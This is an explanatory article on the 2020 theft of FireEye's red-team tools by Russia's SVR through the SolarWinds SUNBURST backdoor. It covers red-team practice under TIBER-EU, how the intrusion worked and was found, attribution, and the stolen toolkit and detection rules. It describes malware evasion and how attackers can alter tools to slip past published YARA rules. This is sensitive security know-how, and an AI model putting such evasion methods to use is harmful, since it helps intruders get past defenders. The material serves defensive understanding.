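# The 2020 theft of FireEye's red-team tools, and security firms as espionage targets

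## What a private red team keeps about its clients

A red team is a group of security professionals authorised to attack an organisation as a real adversary would, to find its weaknesses. Companies, banks and government agencies often hire a private firm for this. FireEye, the American security company whose red-team tools Russian intelligence stole in 2020, said it had been doing this work for over 15 years. A firm with that history holds a good deal of material that would interest a spy. The kind of material depends on how an exercise runs.

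Penetration tests are more common than red team exercises. They are authorised attempts to break into named systems and report the flaws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose glossary much of the field uses, defines penetration testing as testing in which assessors, typically working under specific constraints, try to defeat a system's security features. It defines a red team exercise as a simulated adversary's attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, in conditions that reflect the real world.

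Suppose a bank buys both a penetration test and a red-team exercise. The penetration tester gets the address of the customer website and a week or two to list its faults, and the IT department knows the dates. The red team gets a goal, such as gaining the ability to send a payment from the bank's own systems, and may reach it through a careless employee or a forgotten server. The bank's security staff, called the blue team, do not know about the test, because the bank also wants to learn how they react. People use the terms more loosely in practice. One of NIST's definitions of penetration testing describes evaluators mimicking real attacks with real attackers' tools, and EU law uses "threat-led penetration testing" for what the European Central Bank calls red teaming.

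### From contract to report

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (ECB, 2025) sets out each step of a careful red-team exercise on a bank or other financial firm. (TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming.) The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the financial firms that regulators select to undergo this type of test on their live systems, normally at least every three years. Banks that the EU classes as significant may use only outside testers. The act has applied since 17 January 2025, according to the ECB's guide for supervisors (2025). Exercises in other industries are often shorter and less formal, but they go through much the same stages.

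Under the ECB's model, the testers' contract with the client holds them to security standards at least as strict as the client's own and has clauses on destroying data and giving notice of a breach. Its list of prohibited actions includes destroying equipment without permission, entering systems outside the agreed scope, and blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees. Everyone involved uses a code name for the client. Inside the client, only a small "control team" knows about the test, and it can halt the test at any time.

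The scope lists the client's business functions that the testers may go after and the computer systems behind them. The client sets "flags" within that scope, which are specific targets the testers must try to reach. A separate threat-intelligence team then researches the client much as a hostile group would. It looks for employees' leaked passwords, vulnerable software visible from the internet, web addresses that a customer could mistake for the client's, and sometimes ways into the building. The team uses this research to write attack scenarios, and the control team picks at least three.

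Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers may get in through a deceptive email to an employee or a weakness in a machine that faces the internet. The first machine is seldom the one they want, so they use each password or permission they find to reach the next system. A receptionist's laptop might hold the saved password of a technician who once repaired it, the technician's account might open a server, and the server might hold the keys to the payment database. Real attackers can spend months on this. The testers have less time, so the control team may give them a "leg-up" when they get stuck, such as a working account or a connection to the internal network. The ECB advises against leg-ups that hand over the flags or switch off security controls. The testers log everything they do and brief the control team every week.

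After the test, the red team removes its backdoors (hidden ways back in) and shuts down the channels through which it controlled the client's machines. The passwords and keys it compromised must be deleted or changed. The red team's report is due within four weeks. The blue team, which by now knows about the test, writes its own account of what it noticed, and the two sides then go through the attack step by step.

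### Exploits, zero-days and detection rules

An exploit is code or a technique that makes use of a flaw in software. In late 2021, for example, researchers found a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs written in Java use to keep their logs. If a program logged a certain kind of text, Log4j would treat it as an instruction to fetch code from a computer of the sender's choosing and run it. The exploit could be as simple as a line of text in a website's search box.

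A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, or an exploit for such a flaw. The Log4j flaw was a zero-day in the first days of December 2021, when attackers were using it and its maintainers had not released a fix. It then became a known flaw with a public catalogue number, CVE-2021-44228. CVE numbers (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) let everyone refer to the same flaw and check whether they have installed the fix. An exploit for a known flaw still works against anyone who has not installed the fix.

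Detection rules describe an attack so that security software can match it against activity on a network or computer. A simple rule for Log4j flagged any web request containing the letters "jndi", which the malicious text needed. Attackers soon found ways to scramble the letters so that Log4j would put them back together, and rule writers had to update their rules. Defenders call such rules countermeasures when they publish them to help others recognise a particular tool or attack.

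A supply-chain attack reaches its target by compromising a supplier whose software or access the target trusts. In June 2017 attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to spread destructive malware. The first companies it hit were exposed simply by using ordinary tax software.

### Tools, findings, standing access and knowledge of detection

A testing firm comes out of its exercises with four kinds of asset, and each would serve a thief differently.

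The most obvious thing a private red team keeps is its tools. FireEye (2020) said its own ranged from simple scripts that automate reconnaissance to whole frameworks similar to those testers can buy or download. Some were public tools that its staff had altered to get past basic security products, and others the staff had written themselves. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) suggests that clients ask whether a firm has proprietary tools and can develop its own. A firm may also hold a zero-day for a time, because testers who find a flaw in a widely used product have to report it to the vendor and wait for a fix. A thief could use stolen tools against any organisation, including ones that never dealt with the firm. The tools can become less useful within days if the owner publishes detection rules and a list of the CVEs they rely on, though only against defenders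 who act on the warning. If nobody notices the theft, they may stay useful for years.

A red team's findings record one client's weaknesses. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the final report to cover the attack paths that worked and those that failed, each weakness and its severity, the likely root causes and the order of repairs. The testers should also state how skilled an attacker would have needed to be, and what the testers could have done with more time. An inventory lists any of their software that may still be on the client's machines, typically with file names and the machines' addresses. Logs, screenshots and network maps support the report, and TIBER-EU's procurement guidance has clients ask how long the firm keeps its logs.

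With a stolen report, a thief could follow the testers' path into the client's network without searching for it. The report loses value as the client makes repairs, but the exposure window, the time between finding a weakness and repairing it, can be long. Under the ECB's timetable, the client's repair plan may not be due to the authorities until 18 weeks or more after testing ends, and the repairs can come later still, although the control team may start fixing a critical flaw during the test. A network's general layout changes more slowly than any single flaw, so information about it would stay useful longer.

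The ECB treats any information that attackers could readily use against the client's systems as sensitive, and it wants a register of every copy of the report, with each recipient's name. EU law requires contracts to ensure that neither storing nor destroying test results creates a risk for the client. The ECB also recommends using a new provider for every test. A bank that follows this advice and tests every three years will use three or four firms in a decade, so its safety depends on each of them having destroyed its file.

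Standing access means accounts, keys, software or connections that let a supplier into a client's systems at any time. A red team should have none once an exercise is over. During the exercise it may have leg-up accounts and backdoors, and the ECB's clean-up list includes "kill switches" tied to the scope and the end date. But many security firms also sell services such as monitoring software or email filtering, which need a connection for as long as the customer pays. A thief who stole that access could use it for a supply-chain attack, entering the client's systems disguised as the supplier, until somebody cancelled the account or changed the key.

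A red team's knowledge of what defenders can detect is harder to store in files. Some of it is specific to a client. Under the ECB's procedure, the testers receive the blue team's report, which lists the attack steps it detected and the matching log entries. The rest builds up over many clients, as the firm learns which methods get past which security products. Under the procurement guidance, clients ask whether a firm has a "tailored technique to avoid the detection" of such products, so a good firm is likely to have one. A thief with this knowledge could choose methods that raise no alarm against anyone who runs the same products. The knowledge can't be cancelled like a password, but it gradually becomes less useful, probably over months or years, as vendors rewrite their software.

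### The SVR

The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, took over the KGB's espionage abroad when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Its hackers have been active since about 2008. Security companies name hacking groups independently, so this one is known as APT29 (for "advanced persistent threat"), Cozy Bear, Nobelium and Midnight Blizzard. The group is a state attacker, meaning that it works for a government or takes direction from one. American and allied intelligence agencies attribute it to the SVR, and the evidence is unusually direct, because Dutch intelligence got into the security cameras at the hackers' own office in 2014. The group mostly targets governments, diplomats, political parties and research institutes, and in 2020 American, British and Canadian agencies accused it of trying to steal COVID-19 vaccine research. It is patient, and has stayed inside at least one network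 for more than a year.

### Why an AI developer hires a red team

An AI developer's most valuable asset may be its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's permission or oversight. The original files stay in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Intelligence services have the staff and patience to attempt it, and a government that could not train an equal model itself would find a copy worth a great deal of effort. Developers therefore hire private firms, such as SpecterOps and Irregular, to test whether a state could steal the weights.

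## How Russian intelligence got into FireEye and was caught

In 2020 FireEye held large amounts of all four kinds of asset. The company, based in Milpitas, California, had about 3,300 employees. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that FireEye ran more than 600 red-team exercises a year and that its investigators had worked on more than 1,000 break-ins at other organisations in 2020. FireEye also sold security software that ran on its customers' machines and sent data back. The SVR got in through a program that FireEye had bought from another supplier.

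### A backdoor in a routine update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that administrators use to monitor everything connected to a network. In the spring of 2020, the company offered customers an update that was supposed to contain the usual bug fixes and performance improvements, according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*. Customers installed it because security specialists recommend installing updates.

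The intruders had been inside SolarWinds since at least September 2019. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a build process then turns the source code into the files that customers install. The intruders tampered with the build, using a hidden tool that SolarWinds later named Sunspot, so a programmer who reread the source code would have found nothing wrong. In October 2019 the intruders made a trial run with harmless code to see whether it would appear in the finished product. It did, and they spent the next four or five months on the real implant. Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who became head of SolarWinds in January 2021, told the senators that his investigators had three theories of how the intruders first got in and had not yet settled on one.

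SolarWinds signed the altered file on 24 March 2020. A digital signature lets a customer's computer check that a file comes from its maker and that nobody has changed it since the maker signed it. The malicious code was already in the file when SolarWinds signed it, so the check passed.

FireEye later named the backdoor SUNBURST and published an analysis of it. According to *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the backdoor did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days after installation. The delay made an administrator who then noticed something odd less likely to suspect the update. Next, the backdoor checked the machine for security and analysis programs. If it found certain ones, it stopped and tried again later, and it disabled others by changing their settings. Mandia told the senators that it looked for nearly 50 products,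 including FireEye's.

Once those checks passed, SUNBURST looked up a name in the domain name system (DNS), the directory computers use to match names to numerical addresses. The name contained a coded version of the name of the victim's network. The intruders controlled the part of the directory that answered, so they could read from each request which organisation had installed the update and choose the reply. One kind of reply shut SUNBURST down for good. Another sent it to a second server, through which the intruders could list files, copy in programs, run them or restart the machine. They disguised this traffic as the Orion Improvement Program, a genuine SolarWinds feature.

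### Thousands of recipients, about a hundred victims

Some 17,000 to 18,000 customers downloaded the update, but the intruders did further work on very few of them. By February 2021 Microsoft had identified 60 of its own customers as victims, and the White House had counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The White House's count is about 0.6 per cent of the recipients. The true share is probably lower, because the *Wall Street Journal* reported that about 30 per cent of the victims did not use SolarWinds software. Mandia said that the most common other way in was to try passwords, some of them apparently leaked in earlier breaches elsewhere.

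A break-in of this type takes a lot of labour. FireEye told investors in a filing of 14 December 2020, reproduced by the website Board Cybersecurity, that the compromises did not spread by themselves and each needed careful planning and manual work. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, told the senators that the intruders used separate internet addresses to control each victim. This added to their work, but it also meant that evidence from one victim was of little help to the next. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, estimated that at least 1,000 engineers worked on the campaign. His staff added up the estimated effort in each intrusion, so the figure is a guess, though he said nobody he had asked thought it far off.

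The malware in the 2017 M.E.Doc attack wrecked computers wherever it spread. The SolarWinds intruders had a similar foothold in thousands of organisations, and Mandia told the senators that destruction would have been easier than what the intruders did. They chose to steal information from a few of those organisations. Their targets included several security firms, among them FireEye and the email-security company Mimecast.

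### Inside FireEye

The intruders entered FireEye through its Orion server and first sought passwords, keys and the digital tokens that show a system that someone has already logged in. With these credentials, they could log in as FireEye staff and get past the two-factor check, which asks for a code as well as a password. They then entered the company's Office 365 account, where staff kept email and documents, and searched it by keyword. They concentrated on particular people, mainly employees who worked with the government. They also took red-team tools.

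Mandia said the intruders made short visits, perhaps spending three hours on the network one day, staying away for a week and coming back for a couple of hours. He thought they did not work on FireEye full time because they had 60 to 100 other victims. Brief visits would also have left less for anyone to notice. He said several months passed between the first entry and the discovery, but gave no date for the entry.

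FireEye's report describes how the same group worked across its victims, and the group behaved as if it expected someone to check the logs. They removed their backdoors as soon as they had a working login. They used one set of accounts to connect from outside and different ones to move around inside. They rented servers, mostly in the victim's country, and gave them names copied from the victim's machines. To run a program on a remote computer, they replaced a legitimate program with it, ran it and then restored the original. Mandia compared them to a hotel thief who could have had the master key but preferred to get a separate key for each room.

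For most of the intrusion, FireEye's logs would have shown an employee logging in and reading documents. The pandemic helped the intruders, because most office staff were connecting from home in 2020 and unusual logins were common.

### The second phone

FireEye's employees needed a password and a code from their phone to connect from outside. An intruder with only a stolen password cannot get in, unless they can add another phone to the employee's account and receive the codes on it.

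In late November 2020, FireEye's security staff saw an alert that one employee's account had registered a second phone. Mandia described the incident to two House committees in his *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021). He wrote that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, and Apple had put four new iPhones on sale that October and November. The staff investigated anyway and found that the employee had not registered a new device and that somebody else was using the account.

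Sebenius (2020) reported in *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling* that FireEye had found a suspicious login to its virtual private network, the encrypted connection that staff use from outside the office. The login had passed the two-factor check. The intruders had worked from about two dozen internet addresses in the United States that no one had linked to an attack before.

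Although the intruders already had a backdoor, they registered a phone, probably because they preferred ordinary logins to malware, which is easier to recognise. The phone would have let them log in like any employee working from home, but registering it was the one step that set off an alert.

### From the alert to the kill switch

FireEye investigated the breach as it would have for a client. More than 100 employees worked on the case almost around the clock for several weeks. They had good records because the company already ran its own monitoring software on its machines. FireEye also keeps a catalogue of the traces left in every intrusion it has investigated, which by then went back 17 years. It can often use the catalogue to match a new case to a known group, but this time it found no match. Mandia's staff asked Microsoft and the American intelligence agencies about the internet addresses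 the intruders had used, and nobody had seen those either. The unfamiliar methods and the intruders' narrow choice of people and documents persuaded FireEye that it was dealing with a foreign intelligence service.

FireEye told its government customers and then went public on 8 December, although its lawyers had advised that the law did not require disclosure. Mandia told the senators that FireEye had to report the breach because a security company depends on trust. FireEye released the announcement to investors at 16:01 New York time, a minute after the stock market closed. Its shares had closed at $15.52 and fell as low as $14.00 in late trading. The same day, FireEye published hundreds of rules for detecting the stolen tools.

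The company still did not know how the intruders had got in. Its investigators had followed almost every other lead, and the earliest trace of the intruders was on the Orion server. They decided to decompile the whole Orion product, translating its finished files back towards a form people can read. The update contained 18,000 files, of which 3,500 could run as programs. Decompiling them produced more than a million lines of assembly language, a notation close to a processor's raw instructions that few people can read well. There the investigators found SUNBURST, hidden in a supplier's signed update, which Mandia called the last place anyone would look.

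FireEye warned SolarWinds on 12 December, four days after its first announcement. On 13 December FireEye published its analysis, with rules that let other organisations search their own networks. SolarWinds offered its customers a remedy within about 72 hours of learning of the attack.

FireEye's analysts also noticed that SUNBURST had an off switch. When a copy looked up its name in the directory, it compared the numerical address it received with a built-in list. If the address was on the list, the copy stopped and changed a setting so that it would never run again. The intruders presumably used this to shut down copies in organisations that did not interest them. FireEye worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, which registers and manages internet names, to take control of the name that the copies looked up and make it return an address on the list. Any copy that then asked for instructions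 shut itself down.

This closed the backdoor that the intruders had used, but it did not help organisations where they had already stolen passwords or left other backdoors. Mandia made this point in his House statement. Those organisations had to find and remove the intruders themselves, and they had no standard procedure to follow because the intruders had used different servers and accounts at each one.

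### What the intruders were looking for

In its filing of 8 December, FireEye told investors that the attacker "primarily sought information related to certain government customers". It said it had so far "seen no evidence that the attacker exfiltrated data from our primary systems" for storing customer information from incident-response and consulting work. It said the same of the data that its products collect from customers' networks.

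The assurance in FireEye's filing should cover the main store of red-team test reports, since red-team exercises are consulting work. It carried some weight because FireEye had better logs than most victims and more people able to read them. But the wording is narrow. Exfiltrating data means copying it out of the network, and an intruder can read a report without necessarily doing that. The word "primary" also excludes copies that staff kept elsewhere, such as in their email. Mandia later told the senators that the intruders had gone after emails and documents. They could have reached a draft report that a tester had emailed to a colleague, and the sentence in the filing would still have been true.

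The assurance also gives little indication of what the intruders learned about the government customers who interested them most. Information "related to" a customer could be a contract, a contact list or a discussion of which agency had asked for help with what. FireEye did not say how much of this the intruders got, but they had searched the right mailboxes with the right keywords, so they probably got some of it.

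When FireEye gave this assurance, it had been investigating for about two weeks and did not yet know about SUNBURST. It promised to contact customers directly if it found that their information had been taken, so a later discovery might not have become public. Mandia neither repeated nor withdrew the assurance in his written statement to the House in February 2021. In her article of 8 December, Sebenius shortened it to say that the hackers did not appear to have stolen customer data, which is a much stronger claim than FireEye had made.

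Smith suggested to the senators two reasons why an intelligence service spying on governments would attack companies. A contractor may have a login to a government network and weaker security than the government. And technology companies hunt for the SVR's hackers, so the SVR wants to learn what they know. Both reasons made FireEye an obvious target. The tools look more like a by-product. In describing the stages of the campaign, Mandia put credentials first, email and documents next, and the red-team tools in a final category that varied with the type of victim.

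### The attribution to the SVR

On 8 December FireEye blamed the attack on "a nation with top-tier offensive capabilities" but did not name it. Sebenius reported the same day, from an unnamed source, that investigators suspected hackers close to the Russian government. A week later Fortune (2020) reported that APT29, the SVR's hacking group, was suspected. It also reported that the Russian Embassy had denied involvement and said Russia did not carry out offensive operations in cyberspace. Donald Trump, then president, suggested that China might be responsible instead.

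In February 2021, the companies that had examined the evidence differed in how sure they were that Russia was responsible. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had substantial evidence pointing to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and none pointing anywhere else. Mandia said that the traces fitted Russian espionage best and did not fit Chinese, North Korean or Iranian espionage very well. Kurtz said that CrowdStrike could not confirm the government's view that the intruders were probably Russian, though it had no reason to think it wrong. He explained that the intruders had removed traces of how their software was made, which investigators normally compare with earlier cases.

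On 15 April 2021 the White House formally named the SVR as the perpetrator and said that American intelligence agencies had high confidence in this. The same day, the Treasury announced sanctions against Russian technology companies. It also held the SVR responsible for stealing red-team tools from an American cybersecurity company, which it did not name, and warned that the tools would help attackers everywhere if the SVR used or published them. Neither announcement set out the evidence. In May 2021 the SVR's director, Sergei Naryshkin, told the BBC that the accusation flattered him but that his service had not done it.

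Russia's denial carries little weight, since any intelligence service would be expected to deny the theft, guilty or not. The American finding carries more, although outsiders could not check it. The best public support for it came from FireEye's own records. In December 2020 the company declined to guess who the intruders were and labelled them UNC2452, where UNC stands for "uncategorised". By May 2022 its analysts had merged UNC2452 into APT29 and added a note to the original report saying so. They did this after comparing the cases for well over a year, although they could have left the label unchanged.

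### Skill and luck

Luck played a large part in finding the intruders. SUNBURST sat undetected for months on FireEye's network, even though the company sells software for detecting malware. FireEye discovered the intruders only after they registered a phone, which set off an alert that a busy analyst could have dismissed as somebody's new iPhone. If they had used only the logins they already had, they might have stayed for months longer.

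Still, FireEye was prepared to take advantage of this kind of luck. Its system raised an alert when an account acquired a new phone, and its staff checked the alert with the employee. Any company that uses two-factor codes could take both precautions without a hundred investigators, and they would work against many intruders less careful than the SVR.

Finding SUNBURST took mostly skill, backed by an unusual amount of labour. Mandia said almost all of the investigators had around 10,000 hours of experience. Other capable people had come close to SUNBURST earlier in 2020 and missed it. One group worked for the US Justice Department, which had noticed suspicious activity on a server running Orion. According to beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever*, an extract from Kim Zetter's article in *Wired*, the department's investigators contacted SolarWinds and pointed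 to a specific file. SolarWinds' engineers could not find a vulnerability in their code, and the two sides stopped corresponding after some weeks. If the engineers were checking the source code, their failure is unsurprising, because the intruders had never changed it.

The security firm Volexity had a similar experience with a client. Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (2023), which draws on the same article, includes the account of Volexity's Steven Adair. His team removed a group it called Dark Halo from the client's network, but the group soon returned through a backdoor it had planted three years earlier. Volexity realised only later that these were the SolarWinds intruders.

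Zetter also reported that the Justice Department had called in Mandiant, FireEye's own investigative arm, to look at its server. FireEye's people had therefore encountered the campaign about six months before they uncovered it, but had not recognised it. Their skill can't have changed much in that time. They probably succeeded in November because they were investigating their own network, where they could see everything, take apart any server and assign as many people as they liked. Investigations for clients tend to be more limited, because clients pay by the hour and usually want their systems back.

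The senators asked Mandia whether the government would still have been unaware of the campaign without FireEye. He thought somebody would have uncovered it eventually. He said no officials were surprised when he told them what his company had found, because they had seen strange behaviour on certain networks but could not find the cause. But SUNBURST had been in circulation for nearly nine months by then, and Mandia could not say whether any of the nine agencies had acted before he called.

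Another, simpler defence was to keep Orion off the internet, because SUNBURST could do nothing until it received a reply from outside. Senator Ron Wyden told the hearing that the Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor there never reached its controllers. Ramakrishna confirmed that Orion does not need the internet for its regular work. When Wyden asked whether firewalls that block unnecessary traffic would have offered some protection, Mandia answered that it depended, and that FireEye ran 600 red-team exercises a year and no firewall had ever stopped one. He is probably right about firewalls in general, but a red team can look for another way around, while SUNBURST could only keep trying to call out from wherever the customer had installed it. FireEye's own Orion server evidently had an internet connection, since the intruders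 could not have used it without one.

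## What was in FireEye's stolen toolkit and what the countermeasures did

FireEye has never published the tools the intruders took. On 8 December 2020 it described them in general terms and released rules for detecting them. Most of what outsiders know about the kit comes from those rules, because other security firms used the names and details in them to identify many of the tools.

### About sixty tools

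Bishop Fox, an American firm whose testers compete with FireEye's, found rules for roughly 60 tools and recognised many of the tools as free programs used throughout the industry. Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye's Red Team Tools* classifies 43 per cent of 60 tools as public, often with slight changes, and 40 per cent as FireEye's own work. Picus, which sells software that simulates attacks, could not identify the other 17 per cent because their rules held too little information. It thought most of those were probably altered public tools as well, which would bring the public share to between 52 and 60 per cent.

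The simplest tools were for reconnaissance after a tester had got onto one machine. Beltalowda, FireEye's version of a public program called Seatbelt, checks the security settings of a Windows computer. PuppyHound, based on the public program SharpHound, collects data about the accounts and permissions on a company's network, which helps the tester choose the next machine.

Other tools collected passwords and login tokens. They included the public programs KeeFarce, which extracts passwords from a password manager, and Rubeus, which works with the tickets that Windows networks issue to logged-in users. FireEye also had an altered version of Rubeus called Fluffy, so the intruders got FireEye's changes as well.

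The largest items were frameworks, which let a tester control many compromised machines and run other tools on them. The best known are Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, and Metasploit, which has a free version. FireEye's kit included variants of Beacon, the part of Cobalt Strike that runs on a compromised machine and contacts its operator for instructions. Palo Alto Networks listed the rules for detecting Beacon's network traffic, and some of their names refer to USA Today or Microsoft Office. FireEye's testers had presumably disguised the traffic as visits to the newspaper's website or as an Office program, much as the SVR disguised SUNBURST's traffic. GoRat, a program for controlling a machine remotely, seems to have been FireEye's own work. Bishop Fox thought its features were standard and available in many free frameworks.

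FireEye said that many of the tools were already in CommandoVM, its own free package for testers. It also said that the tools used well-known methods and that none contained a zero-day. Nobody outside the company could check this directly. But FireEye made the same statement about zero-days in its filing to investors, where a false statement could have had legal consequences, and the firms that studied the detection rules found nothing to contradict it.

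### Sixteen known flaws

FireEye also published a list of 16 software vulnerabilities (CVEs) to fix so that the tools would be less effective. RSM, an accounting and consulting firm, gave its readers the list as an order of priority. Half of the vulnerabilities were in Microsoft products, and the rest were in remote-access equipment from Fortinet, Pulse Secure and Citrix, and in business software from Adobe, Atlassian and Zoho. All 16 had fixes, and nine scored 9.8 or 10 on the standard ten-point severity scale.

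One of them, CVE-2019-0708, was in the Windows remote desktop feature. An attacker could exploit it without a password or any mistake by the user, so malware could have used it to spread from machine to machine by itself. Microsoft released a fix on 14 May 2019. The newest, CVE-2020-1472, was in the way Windows computers prove their identity to the server that manages all the accounts on a company's network. Anyone already on the network could use it to take over that server. Microsoft released the first fix on 11 August 2020, four months before FireEye's announcement.

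The oldest flaw, CVE-2014-1812, could still be useful to a red team even though Microsoft had dealt with it in May 2014. Administrators could set a password on many machines at once, and Windows stored it in a form that any employee could read and decode. Microsoft's update stopped administrators from storing more passwords this way but did not delete the old ones, so a company that installed it on the first day could still have readable passwords on its network in 2020. One of FireEye's tools, ADPassHunt, appears to have searched for them.

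Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing security flaws, found 7.5 million instances of the 16 flaws still present among its customers, according to *Unpacking the CVEs in the FireEye Breach* (Paturi, 2021). Five flaws, all in Microsoft products, accounted for more than 99 per cent of these instances, and attackers had already used all five.

| Flaw | Product | First fix | Earlier attackers, according to Paturi |
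|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2016-0167 | Windows | April 2016 | Criminals targeting shops, restaurants and hotels |
| CVE-2017-11774 | Outlook | October 2017 | APT33, a group usually linked to Iran |
| CVE-2019-0604 | SharePoint | February 2019 | Emissary Panda, a group usually linked to China, against governments |
| CVE-2019-0708 | Windows | May 2019 | Mainly criminals using other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency |
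| CVE-2020-1472 | Windows | August 2020 | The Ryuk ransomware gang, TA505 and MuddyWater |

Qualys had a product to sell, and it counted machines rather than companies, so one firm with thousands of neglected computers would appear thousands of times. Even so, the tools would clearly have worked in many places, although companies with these flaws were already open to gangs that did not have the tools.

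### What a detection rule matches

FireEye published its rules on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It created the page on 3 December, five days before the announcement and probably about a week after its staff noticed the second phone. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, counted 311 rules in the first release. Mandia said the total was more than 500 by 26 February 2021.

The rules came in four formats because security products check different things. NSFOCUS counted 165 rules for YARA, which searches files for patterns of text or data, and 88 in OpenIOC, a format for describing the traces an attack leaves on a computer, such as a file in an unusual place. It also counted 24 for ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and 34 for Snort, which inspects network traffic. If a tool got past the file rules, the Snort rules might still detect it when it contacted its operator. In its notes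 on the rules, FireEye (2020) separated those that should work almost immediately from those that each user would have to adjust first.

One of the YARA rules was for Rubeus. In simplified form it reads:

```
IF   the file begins with "MZ"
AND  the file contains "658C8B7F-3664-4A95-9572-A3E5871DFC06"
THEN report it as Rubeus
```

Windows programs begin with the letters MZ, so the first line rules out documents and pictures. The long number identifies the project that produced Rubeus. Microsoft's programming software creates one for each new project and puts it in the finished file. Another program is very unlikely to contain the same number by chance, so the rule should raise few false alarms.

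But the number doesn't affect how Rubeus works, so an attacker can replace it and the program will run as before while the rule no longer matches. John Bambenek, a security researcher, used this rule as his example in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Writing Yara Rules for Fun and Profit*. He divided a program into the code that does the work, the text it displays and the incidental data left over from building it. Changing the working code takes a good understanding of it, but anyone with a suitable editor can change the text and the leftover data. Many of FireEye's rules matched only the text or leftover data, and he expected those rules to be useful for a short time.

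His extreme case was an old Snort rule for a Windows flaw from 2000. The researcher who found the flaw had published a demonstration that opened a window titled "BEAVIS" containing the words "yep yep", and the rule matched those words. It would catch someone who ran the demonstration unchanged but miss any serious use of the flaw.

Bambenek did not think FireEye had made a mistake. FireEye specialises in identifying attackers, and leftover text is good evidence for that because it may show which spelling the programmer uses or which copy of a tool the attacker started from. In Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Breach*, Brian Kime, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said he expected the thieves to have to modify the tools to avoid the rules, and thought the modifications would identify whoever was using them. This would help only once an investigator had found a modified copy and connected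 it to a known group.

FireEye couldn't publish the rules for everyone without letting the SVR download them too and test an altered tool against all of them before using it. An intelligence service that had spent months preparing SUNBURST would not have found this difficult. The rules were a better defence against less careful people who might get the tools later, if the SVR leaked or sold them. They also caught people who had nothing to do with the theft. The Rubeus rule matches the public version, so a criminal who had downloaded Rubeus would set it off.

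### Why FireEye gave the rules away

FireEye said it released the rules to everyone, instead of only adding them to its own products for its customers, because it did not know whether the attacker would use the tools or publish them. Either way, anyone could be a victim, and most organisations buy their security software from other companies. FireEye therefore wrote the rules in open formats that its competitors could use, and shared them with the Department of Homeland Security.

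FireEye's competitors quickly used the countermeasures. Palo Alto Networks built matching protections into its products, used the rules to find possible samples of the tools, and searched some customers' records for signs of them. It called the release "a class act" and said FireEye had done more than was required and more than companies had done in the past. Bishop Fox was impressed by the disclosure, and Picus called the response mature and transparent. Mimecast, another victim of the campaign, credited FireEye's information in *FireEye Attack Raises the Bar on Cyber Resilience for Everyone* with helping defenders anticipate and reduce the threat. The praise was probably sincere, though these companies were also getting several hundred free rules that they could add to products they sell.

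Releasing the rules was a considerable setback for FireEye's own testers. The rules detect the tools whether a Russian spy or a FireEye tester is using them, so any client with up-to-date security software could now detect FireEye's red team. Testers call a tool "burned" once defenders can recognise it. Picus's breakdown lists about 24 tools of FireEye's own, and the team would have had to rewrite or replace those as well as the altered public ones. FireEye did not estimate the work involved. Its testers could make the same quick changes as an attacker to avoid the weaker rules, and they knew the code better than anyone, so they may have lost months of work rather than years.

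The decision to publish the detection rules was easier because the tools had already lost much of their value to FireEye. A red team can hardly use tools on a client's systems without telling the client that it knows the SVR also has them. If FireEye had withheld the rules and an attacker had then used one of the tools on a hospital, the company would have had to explain why it hadn't shared a way to detect the tool.

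Picus and Bishop Fox could reconstruct much of the toolkit from FireEye's detection rules, and so could anyone planning an attack. Neither firm found a technique that was new to it, so attackers probably learned very little from the rules.

NSFOCUS advised other firms with red-team tools to encrypt them, limit who can open them and check the access records for anything unusual. Encryption would help if a thief copied a disk, but it would do less against intruders like FireEye's, who logged in as employees and could have opened whatever those employees could. The access records would have been more useful, provided somebody noticed a tester's account downloading the whole kit at once.

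### How much the theft helped the attackers

FireEye said it did not believe the theft would "greatly advance the attacker's overall capabilities". The U.S. Treasury gave a graver warning in April 2021, in *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority*, that use or release of the tools would "create additional opportunities for malign actors to target computer systems worldwide".

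These statements can both be true. FireEye was talking about the SVR, which had carried out the SolarWinds campaign without needing FireEye's tools, while the Treasury was talking about anyone who might get them, including much less skilled attackers. Both also had reasons to lean the way they did, since FireEye wanted to reassure its customers after the theft and the Treasury was justifying sanctions. The Treasury's statement did not mention that FireEye had published hundreds of rules or that the flaws had fixes.

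The firms that examined the rules mostly agreed with FireEye. Bishop Fox found nothing "particularly alarming", and Picus did not expect a high impact. NSFOCUS disagreed, calling the tools a time bomb and comparing them with the hacking tools that leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and that others later used in destructive attacks. But the NSA's tools, unlike FireEye's, included zero-days. Schneier's *FireEye Hacked* quotes the *New York Times*'s judgement that the NSA's tools were probably more useful because the American government creates purpose-built weapons, while FireEye's red team largely imitated malware it had seen in attacks.

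The SVR already had much of what the FireEye exploits offered. In July 2020, before FireEye knew of the intrusion, American, British and Canadian agencies published a list of flaws that the SVR's hackers were exploiting. It included flaws in Fortinet, Pulse Secure and Citrix equipment that are also among the 16 flaws FireEye listed.

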